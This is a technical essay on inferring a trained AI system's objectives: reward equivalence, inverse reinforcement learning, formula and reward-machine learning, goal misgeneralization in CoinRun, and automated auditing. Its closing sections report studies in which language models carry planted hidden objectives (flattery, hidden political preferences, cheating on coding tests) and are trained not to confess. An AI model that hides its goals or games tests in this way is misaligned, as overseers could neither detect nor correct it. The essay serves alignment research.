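The language also can't express every goal. Davidson and colleagues left out two games as too complex and six as unclear, and they don't know how to write abstract goals, such as doing well in school, as programs. A more powerful language could express some of these goals, but it would make duplicates harder to remove. In a general-purpose programming language, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs give the same scores, so no algorithm can always compute a canonical form.

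Choosing the most expressive language doesn't solve the problem. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that reward machines, temporal logic and three others can each express a ranking of policies that the other four cannot. Only one of the 17 can express every ranking, and it does so by writing out each objective as a ranking of all policies. An objective in that form is no shorter than a description of every choice it would lead to, and a generator could never list all such objectives.

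### When two reward functions are one objective

Whatever language an investigator chooses, different reward functions can express the same objective. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

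R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If two states, A and B, have Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, and γ = 0.9, then moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Staying in B adds 9 − 10 = −1, and staying in A adds 0.

These changes cancel out. An agent that starts in A, moves to B and returns gains 9, then loses 10 one step later, which counts as 9 after discounting. If it stays in B instead, it loses 1 at every later step, and those losses also have a discounted total of 9. In general, the agent gains a state's potential on entering and loses it on leaving, so the total changes only by −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

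Reading a reward function directly can be misleading. If R is zero everywhere, the agent has no reason to prefer any policy to any other. Yet R′ gives a reward of 9 for going to B and −10 for leaving, which looks like a strong attraction to B.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward function other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can alter which policies are optimal.

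In a known environment, changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes also leaves the ranking of policies the same, as long as the action's average reward doesn't change. For example, if an action leads to B or C with equal probability, rewards of 5 and 5 can be replaced with 0 and 10. The reward for an impossible move can be anything. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change S′-redistribution, and states that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically if and only if potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other.

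### A canonical form for rewards

STARC uses this rule to construct a canonical form, which its creators need for measuring how far apart two reward functions are. One version starts from any fixed policy. Let V(s) be the expected discounted total that this policy collects from state s. The program replaces each reward by the average, over the possible next states s′, of

R(s, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

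Suppose the original objective gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in B, and the fixed policy always goes to A. Under the original rewards, this policy gets no reward from either state, so V is zero and the formula leaves the rewards unchanged. Under the shaped rewards, the policy gets a reward of −10 when it leaves B, so V(B) = −10 and V(A) = 0.

| Move | Original reward | After shaping | Canonical form of both |
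|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For example, the calculation for the move from A to B is 10 − 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1. Averaging over next states removes S′-redistribution, and dividing every entry by a measure of the table's size, such as its largest entry, removes scaling. Two reward functions then have the same table exactly when they rank policies identically.

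DENDRAL's centroid and branch order served the same purpose for ring-free molecules. A program can compare DENDRAL's strings exactly, but the entries here are real numbers that may have to be estimated. Skalse and colleagues had to estimate distances from samples when they tested their method on a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. The distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimated distance to the exact opposite objective was about 1.71. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly by similarity, which was enough for their purpose, but a generator that used such estimates to remove duplicates would keep many it should discard.

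The canonical form doesn't make the set of objectives finite either. In the three-state example, every value of x still gives a different table.

### Which differences matter

Chemists had to decide whether to count stereoisomers as different molecules. Whether to count two objectives as different depends on what the investigator wants to predict. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function make no difference for a range of purposes. The table combines some of the paper's results with the rule for ranking policies, all for a fixed environment.

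| Purpose | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Finding the optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Ranking all policies | Potential shaping, positive scaling, S′-redistribution |
| Predicting an agent that makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution |
| Predicting how such a judge compares short stretches of behaviour | Changes to the rewards for impossible moves |

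Scaling matters in the third row because it changes how often the agent errs. In the usual model of such an agent, if one of two actions is better by 1, the agent chooses it about 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%.

If only optimal policies matter, the list becomes finite. With four states and three actions, there are exactly 2,401 objectives, one for each way of choosing which actions are optimal in each state. Every combination is possible because a reward of 0 for the chosen actions and −1 for the others produces it. The list is complete and has no duplicates, but it covers only optimal behaviour in one environment. In the training warehouse, reaching the green door and reaching the nearest door would be a single entry.

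Investigators usually care most about environments the system has not yet encountered, and for those the two entries must be separate. When the action leads to B or C with equal probability, rewards of 5 and 5 are equivalent to rewards of 0 and 10. In a new building where the action always leads to B, it earns 5 under the first objective and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, a reward function equivalent to the true one in the old environment can have any expected values in the new one. To predict behaviour there, an investigator must use a stricter standard of equivalence, which makes the list longer.

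### No counterpart to valence

An investigator can meet the second and third conditions for a complete list by fixing the features, the allowed rewards and the maximum size, though doing so has drawbacks. The first condition, that the language can express the truth, is harder to meet. The evidence for valence came from other compounds, so chemists could rely on valence before they knew anything about an unknown sample's structure. There is no comparable theory of which objectives a trained system can have.

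The nearest candidate comes from decision theory. Subramani and colleagues describe a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. If an agent's preferences obey four axioms of rationality, it acts as though it assigned a number to every outcome and maximised the average. Later researchers added axioms about time and derived Markov rewards, though with a discount that can vary from one move to the next.

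The axioms would justify a language of reward functions if trained systems obeyed them, but they are standards for rational choice, and training isn't guaranteed to produce a system that meets them. They also exclude far less than valence does, because any assignment of numbers to outcomes satisfies the original four axioms. They don't specify which features of the world the numbers depend on.

The evidence for Davidson and colleagues' language is of a different kind from the evidence for valence. They started from an existing planning language, found games it couldn't express, and revised their own language as they translated more games. Because they designed it to fit those games, its success with them doesn't show whether it would fit the next hundred, or a goal that no person invented.

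In DENDRAL, the empirical formula limits the list of candidate molecules before the generator starts. No measurement does this for an AI system's goals. An investigator who lists reward machines with up to three states chose that limit without a measurement to base it on. The size of a neural network limits what it can compute, but a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so this limit is useless for making a list. The investigator can try four states if no machine with three fits the system's behaviour, but even if one fits, a larger machine may fit just as well.

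## Listing every objective that fits the behaviour

Once an investigator has chosen a language for objectives, they want to find every objective in it that the system's behaviour doesn't rule out. A program can list these if the language contains finitely many formulas or machines, but if it contains infinitely many reward functions, the investigator has to describe the remaining set another way, such as with a system of inequalities.

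### Inequalities in place of a list

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the basic case, the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, and the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the column of rewards, one for each state. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy π, and P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a. The policy is optimal if and only if

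(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix and γ the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the discounted total that the policy collects from each state. The condition therefore compares the next states that the policy leads to with those that action a leads to. No action may lead, on average, to states with a higher total.

A simple example is an environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The observed agent switches from A to B and then stays in B. The rewards per step in A and B are r_A and r_B, and the discount factor is γ. The agent's total discounted reward is r_B/(1 − γ) starting from B and r_A + γr_B/(1 − γ) starting from A. In either state, the agent's action leads to B and the other action leads to A, so its policy is optimal exactly when B's total is at least as high as A's. The difference between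 the totals is r_B − r_A for any discount factor, so this holds exactly when r_B ≥ r_A.

This inequality covers every state-based reward function that fits, including rewards for A and B of 0 and 1, −5 and 3, and 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called the existence of so many solutions degeneracy and suggested ways to pick one. As Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a preference for wide margins alone selects −1 for A and 1 for B, even though the behaviour supports 0 and 0.1 equally well.

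An investigator who worries about overlooked goals can keep the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour and search it with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear inequalities. The investigator maximises r_A − r_B to find out whether any reward in the set favours A over B. The maximum is 0, so none does. This one calculation eliminates infinitely many hypotheses, but only within this language and only for an agent that behaves optimally.

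### A formula for every feasible reward

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, call the set of all rewards that make the observed policy optimal the feasible reward set. They give a formula that produces its members directly when rewards may depend on the action as well as the state:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average of V over the next states) − ζ(s, a).

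V(s) can be any number for each state. The penalty ζ(s, a) is zero for the actions the agent takes and can be any number from zero upwards for the others. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, choosing V(A) = 9, V(B) = 10 and a penalty of 0.9 for both unused actions gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A:

| State and action | V(s) − γV(next state) | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, switch | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
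| B, stay | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, stay | 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, switch | 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The formula generates an infinite set of rewards. Every choice of V and ζ gives a feasible reward, and every feasible reward comes from exactly one choice, because V(s) is the total reward the policy collects from s and ζ(s, a) is what the agent would lose by taking action a once in s. Many of these rewards differ only by potential shaping, so they express the same objective. Setting V to zero everywhere keeps one reward from each group of equivalent rewards, leaving only the penalties ζ.

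Metelli and colleagues point out that watching an optimal agent doesn't reveal the size of those penalties. If the agent never takes an action, it may find that action slightly worse than the alternative or catastrophic. The difference matters when the environment changes. Their theory of transferring a reward to a new environment assumes that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one, and they consider this assumption unavoidable without further evidence. It fails for the warehouse robot, because the objectives "green door" and "nearest door" lead to different doors in some buildings.

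### Estimating the set from samples

Usually the observer has to estimate the environment and the policy from samples, and errors in these estimates change the set of feasible rewards. Metelli and colleagues therefore require every truly feasible reward to be close to some reward in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set to be close to a truly feasible one. Without the second requirement, the observer could return all reward functions.

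To list every reward that fits the behaviour, all the observer needs to identify about the policy is one action that the agent takes in each state. Excluding the wrong rewards as well is harder, because the observer has to identify every action the agent takes in each state.

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) extend the guarantee to the whole set of rewards at once. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards between −1 and 1. They define the distance between two rewards as the largest difference between their values for any state, action and step. An algorithm meets their standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the algorithm's estimated set, and vice versa. Unlike DENDRAL's guarantee, this one allows an error of up to ε and a probability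 of failure of up to δ.

Their algorithm samples every action in every state equally often until its error bounds fall below ε. They prove that the number of samples it needs is the best possible, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps, in which the transition probabilities can change over time, the number grows as

(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S).

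If the probabilities stay the same, H² replaces H³. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples, and so does doubling the number of states in large environments. The constants leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. For 20 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, unchanging probabilities, an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the lower bound is about 14,000 samples, meaning that some environments require at least that many, while the upper bound for the algorithm is about 2.3 billion. Both figures assume that the observer already knows the policy.

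A narrower language for rewards can make the estimate less reliable. Suppose one action leads to state X with probability 50.1% and otherwise to state Y, another leads to each with probability 50%, and the agent chooses the first. If rewards depend only on the state, X must be worth at least as much as Y. But an observer who estimates the 50.1% as 49.9% would conclude that Y is worth at least as much as X. Metelli and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that a tiny error in estimating the environment can produce a large error in the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. The problem disappears when rewards may also depend on the action, because a tiny bonus for the chosen action makes up the difference. They also show that requiring the observed action to beat the alternatives by a minimum margin can leave the estimated set empty.

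An observer who has only recorded data can't find out what would have happened after an action that nobody took. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) addresses this setting, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes the targets researchers use in it, which are the tightest subset and superset of the feasible set that an algorithm can learn. The superset contains every feasible reward, so it is the better choice when the concern is overlooking a goal, but it may also include many rewards that better data would exclude.

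None of the feasible-set methods available in 2024 scaled to large state spaces, according to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024). A ten-by-ten black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, so a sampling method that visits each one cannot work in practice.

### More agents and more environments

A suboptimal agent can provide information that an optimal one cannot. Suppose a second agent has the same objective but stays in A forever, and the observer knows that it loses at most 4.5 in total reward by doing so. At a discount of 0.9, an agent that starts in A loses 9(r_B − r_A) by never leaving, so r_B − r_A is at most 0.5. The optimal agent's behaviour already shows that the difference is at least 0, so it must lie between 0 and 0.5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) analyses this combination of agents and finds that estimating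 the set of compatible objectives takes more data than with a single agent.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not require an optimal agent and intersects the constraints from several imperfect ones. Each constraint depends on a limit on how badly that agent performs. If the limit is too low, the intersection can exclude the true reward, much as a false constraint in CONGEN could exclude the right molecule.

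Watching the same objective being pursued in different environments provides information about a different part of the problem, as NMR did for the amines. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two experts in sufficiently different environments can be enough to learn a reward that transfers to any new transition probabilities. With one expert, its guarantee covers only small changes in those probabilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method for choosing which environments to observe within a fixed budget. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so it can't recover an objective that depends on a feature nobody included.

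### Formulas that fit examples

A program can search for individual formulas in temporal logic. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, start with two finite sets of behaviours and require a formula that is true of every behaviour in the positive set and false of every behaviour in the negative set. Each behaviour is infinite but eventually repeats a loop, so a computer can store it. A formula's size is its number of distinct subformulas.

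The search relies on a SAT solver, a program that determines whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given set of logical conditions:

1. The program sets the size n to 1.
2. It describes an unknown formula as n numbered nodes. True-or-false variables record which symbol each node carries and which lower-numbered nodes it connects to.
3. It adds conditions that make the nodes a proper formula and make that formula classify every example correctly.
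4. If the solver finds a solution, the program reads off the formula. Otherwise it increases n by 1 and tries again.

Suppose a robot in the positive example spends two steps elsewhere, then reaches a green door and stays there, while the robot in the negative example never reaches the door. The size-1 formula g, meaning "at the green door", doesn't separate the examples because neither robot starts at the door. The size-2 formula "eventually g" does separate them.

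Neider and Gavran prove that the search always ends if no behaviour is in both sets, and that no smaller formula fits than the one it returns. The solver rules out the smaller formulas without listing them. But several formulas can share the smallest size, and the correct one may be larger. "Eventually always g" has size 3 and also fits the robot's behaviour. It requires the robot to remain at the door, whereas "eventually g" allows it to leave.

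The investigator can list every formula of a given size that fits the behaviour by excluding each one the program finds and repeating the search until the solver shows that none remain. The list will include formulas with the same meaning, such as "always not g" and "not eventually g", because the solver treats them as different. The solver can also return the same formula twice with its nodes numbered differently, unless the investigator excludes those repeats too.

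A faster version runs the search on parts of the data and combines the results in a decision tree. It handles hundreds of examples but no longer guarantees the smallest formula. In *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), the user writes part of the formula and a solver fills in the gaps. This saves work in the same way that a chemist's superatoms do.

The need for negative examples is a serious limitation for inferring goals, because a record of what an AI system does doesn't show which behaviours would fail to meet its goals. With only positive examples, a formula that is always true fits any behaviour, just as a reward of zero everywhere does.

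### Reward machines from a policy

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) use differences in the agent's choices instead of negative examples of this kind. They assume the observer sees the environment and the agent's actions but not its rewards or the state of its reward machine.

In the running example, an agent patrols a grid in the order A, B, C, D. From the same A cell, it heads for B if it has only been in A so far, but for C if it has already visited B and slipped back. Because the agent's choice differs, the two histories must have brought the machine to different states. The program collects such pairs of histories and asks a SAT solver for a machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different states. If there is at least one pair, the machine needs more than one state.

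The guarantee requires the agent's choices after every sequence of labels up to a finite length, and a correct upper limit on the number of machine states. Shehab and colleagues calculate a sufficient length from this limit and the number of environment states. The algorithm then recovers a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that the two lead to the same choices after every history possible in that environment.

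The method returns only one machine from this class, and two machines in the class may lead to different choices elsewhere. The result also depends on the assumption that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Shehab and colleagues leave open how much data an observer needs to estimate the agent's choices well enough.

### Coins and gems

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two objects. Each object is red or blue, a coin or a gem, and on the left or the right, so there are eight kinds. For each feature, a conjunctive goal either requires one value or ignores the feature, which gives 3³ = 27 goals, including "blue coin", "on the right" and "anything". A larger language lets any set of kinds count as success, which gives 2⁸ = 256 goals.

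Assume that the agent's choice always means that the chosen object satisfies its goal and the rejected one does not. Three choices then narrow both lists:

| Chosen | Rejected | Conjunctive goals left | Sets of objects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none yet | 27 | 256 |
| red coin, right | blue gem, left | 7 | 64 |
| blue coin, right | red coin, left | 2 | 16 |
| red gem, right | blue coin, left | 1 | 4 |

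After the first choice, a conjunctive goal can require one or more of red, coin and right, which gives seven goals. In the second choice, the agent took a blue object, which eliminates every goal that requires red, and rejected a coin, which eliminates the goal "coin". That leaves "on the right" and "coin on the right". The third choice leaves only "on the right".

In the larger language, each choice settles two kinds of object and divides the number of sets by four. The three choices say nothing about a blue gem on the right or a red gem on the left, so four sets remain:

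- everything on the right
- everything on the right except blue gems
- everything on the right, and red gems on the left
- coins on the right, and red gems on either side

Four possibilities fit the agent's choices, but an investigator who used only conjunctive goals would see just one and might conclude that they had identified the agent's goal. The restriction to conjunctive goals excluded the other three before the agent did anything. Listing all four also shows what to test next. If the agent takes a blue gem on the right over a red gem on the left, only "everything on the right" remains. If it takes the red gem, only the last set remains.

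### From a goal to a choice

The counts in the table depend on an assumption about how the agent acts on its goal. DENDRAL used a theory of fragmentation to predict a spectrum for each molecule. Likewise, a model of behaviour predicts the choices each goal would lead to, and different models leave different goals on the list.

An optimal agent, for example, may choose either object if both satisfy its goal or neither does. Its choice therefore rules out only the goals that the rejected object satisfies and the chosen one does not. Under this weaker assumption, the three choices reduce the 27 conjunctive goals to 20, then 15, then 12, and the 256 sets to 192, then 144, then 108, with "anything" still on both lists after the third choice.

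If the agent also makes mistakes, we can rank the goals by probability but can't rule any out. Suppose it takes the better object 90% of the time and chooses at random between equally good objects. The three choices then have a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 if the goal is "on the right", 0.225 if it is "red gem" and 0.001 if it is "on the left". If all 27 goals were equally likely beforehand, "on the right" ends up with a probability of only about 20%.

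Mistakes can also be informative if the agent makes worse mistakes less often, as in the usual noisy model. The observer can then use how often the agent picks one option over another to estimate how much more it values that option, including penalties that can't be inferred from an optimal agent's behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, describes all the rewards that fit such an agent and shows that observing it under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the remaining ambiguity. This extra precision depends entirely on the noise having the assumed form.

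People's mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose someone divides the value of a prize by 1 plus the delay in days. On day 0, a prize of 10 on day 10 is worth 10/11 = 0.91 and a prize of 15 on day 12 is worth 15/13 = 1.15, so the person plans to wait for the larger prize. On day 10, the smaller prize is worth 10 and the larger one 15/3 = 5, so the person takes the smaller one. A model that assumes a constant discount factor can't fit both choices, whatever values it assigns to the prizes, because an agent with a constant discount factor would never reverse its preference. A model with random noise can treat one choice as a mistake, but if the person makes the same choice every time, the model will infer the wrong preference with growing confidence.

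*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reviews work by Owain Evans and colleagues that builds such biases into the model of behaviour and infers them together with the preferences. This works only for biases the researchers have thought of, so the model of behaviour also has the problem of unconceived alternatives.

### Any goal fits some planner

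Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who assumes nothing about the agent's rationality. They model the agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the agent if p(R) equals the observed policy. Any reward function can fit any policy, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. In the coin-and-gem example, all 256 sets would still fit after any number of choices.

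More data on behaviour would not narrow down the objectives, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. This matters for a machine meant to act on a person's goals, because whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

One would normally prefer the simplest explanation, and the main contribution of the paper is an argument that this fails too. It measures the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as possible:

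- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always outputs the observed policy.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can reconstruct the policy from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd pairs are close to this minimum because they add only a few lines of code to the policy. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds very little, so an agent that competently seeks objects on the right is about as simple to describe as one that wants objects on the left and always picks what it wants least.

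A sensible explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify the agent's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation has to state how strong the effect is in each case, and different judges would divide the behaviour differently between preferences and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about complexity as a conjecture supported by such examples. The result about simple pairs also depends on the programming language. The sensible pair could have the shortest program in a contrived language, although no one has an independent reason to choose that language.

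Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument leaves room for additional assumptions. People regularly agree about what others want and what mistakes those others make, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't justify them.

The most practical response is to learn the planner from cases where the goal is already known. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* (2019), an early attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising, starts with a planner close to the usual noisy model and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. Chemists used a similar procedure when they tested their fragmentation rules on known compounds. Instead of assuming nothing about rationality, this approach makes two fairly weak assumptions: that someone knows the goals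 in the test cases, and that the agent plans the same way in the others. For people, deciding what the goals are in the test cases requires the same kind of judgement that is in dispute. The impossibility result still holds, but only for an observer who makes no such assumptions.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Even a small error in the model can remove the true objective. Suppose an agent can choose a reward of 1 now or 4 after three steps, and its discount factor is 0.5. The later reward is worth 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 to the agent, so it takes the immediate one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the later reward is at most 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the immediate one. The true ratio is 4, so the observer's list excludes the true objective, even though it contains every reward that fits the assumed model.

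Some errors in the observer's assumptions about the agent are harmless. For example, if an agent is twice as consistent as the observer assumes, the observer infers differences between rewards that are twice as large as they should be, but the ranking of policies stays the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far an agent can depart from the standard models of optimal and noisy behaviour before an observer draws wrong conclusions about its reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the resulting errors and finds that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

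A correct model doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that many models leave too much ambiguity for the inferred reward to transfer to other transition probabilities or another discount factor. In the earlier example of potential shaping, the shaped reward includes 9 for moving from A to B and −1 for each step spent in B. At a discount factor of 0.9 it is equivalent to no reward, so even perfect data cannot distinguish the two. But moving to B and staying there is worth 9 − 1 = 8 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, and 9 − 99 = −90 to one with a discount factor of 0.99.

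## Goals of trained neural networks

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The network would therefore get the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin, go right or go to the wall, just as the green door and the nearest door were the same door in the training warehouse.

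In the test levels, the coin was in random places. The network still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Counting collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

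More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20%.

### Where the rival goals came from

Langosco and colleagues had to think of candidate goals themselves because they had no program to generate them. They proposed that "move right" explained the agent's behavior, but acknowledged that other goals might too, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left. To distinguish between these two, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so it was not just heading for the wall. The result supports "move right", but it fits "get as far as possible from the start"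 equally well. A version of DENDRAL for goals would have listed both.

The agent also had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on it, but the actor kept going past that point. Even in this small system, then, "the agent's goal" could mean two different things. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined CoinRun agents trained with the same algorithm, and its results suggest that an agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

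### Language models that propose hypotheses

A person can watch an agent play a game, but nobody can read a language model's responses to every possible prompt. Researchers therefore use other language models to read samples of the responses and suggest hypotheses. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model before and after a change such as extra training:

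1. They sort prompts into groups by topic and give the same prompts to both versions.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from one group and writes a statement of how the two versions differ.
3. Another language model receives this statement and a new response, without knowing which version wrote it, and scores which version it resembles.
4. A statistical test keeps the statement only if the scores separate the two versions. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

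To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona and left the other alone. They used 36 personas, with four runs for each, and looked for the persona only in the 35 groups of prompts about other traits. In every run, at least one group produced a hypothesis that matched the persona, and on average 65% did. But they had picked these 36 personas because their traits were concrete enough to show up in ordinary text, so the result is weak evidence that the method would find subtler traits.

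They then applied the method to real changes. In one case they compared Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, with a version trained on the written reasoning of another model. On one set of prompts, about 108 of 135 hypotheses passed the test. The correction limits how many of those are false, but the procedure does not estimate how many real differences the proposer missed. It also would not detect a goal that both versions share.

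Other methods get their hypotheses from different sources. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a similar comparison that collects differences from individual pairs of responses, groups them, and summarises each group in the form "Model A does X more". In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write reward functions as code and improve them by evolutionary search until they fit recorded expert behaviour. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models trained to describe another network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Given the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, one of these oracles correctly reported that the training data contained risky financial advice, although the prompt was harmless.

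A researcher can also question the model itself. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to report their hidden objectives, and distinguishes determining whether a model has a hidden objective from getting it to state the objective. In these experiments the hidden objective was an instruction in the model's prompt, but a model that acquired a goal in training may have no such text to repeat.

Some tests only work once an investigator has a hypothesis. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) treats how quickly a model learns a behaviour as a sign of whether the behaviour was already there, so the investigator has to choose which behaviour to teach.

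### Counting misses with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how often these methods fail by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2025, in which three of four human teams found a language model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model so that they could repeat the test many times.

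Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in models, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism towards laws that regulate AI. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In each run, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each success rate in the table comes from 896 runs.

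| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | A helper model writes many fragments of text, and the model continues them outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The model has to continue answers that a helper model has begun | 51.6% |
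| Petri summaries | The investigator reads summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

The investigator did worse with honesty steering or the Petri summaries than with no tools. Honesty steering often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. The Petri summaries narrowed its search. It found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without them and in only 37 with them. But the summaries raised the number of runs in which it found a tendency to defer to users from 17 to 41.

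Some investigations failed even though the investigator had the evidence. One model became more and more excited as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator interpreted it as flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool that reads activations picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with generating the right one. DENDRAL, by contrast, could generate every structure but often couldn't choose between them.

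Repeating an audit helps less than one would expect from the average success rate. The investigator's average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and undergone the stricter training against confession. If each run independently had a 22.2% chance of finding the behaviour, the probability that at least one of 16 runs would find it would be 1 − 0.778¹⁶, or about 98%. But the investigator finds some behaviours nearly every time and others almost never, so that assumption fails. Sixteen runs also produce 160 guesses, and an investigator who doesn't know the answer still has to work out which is right.

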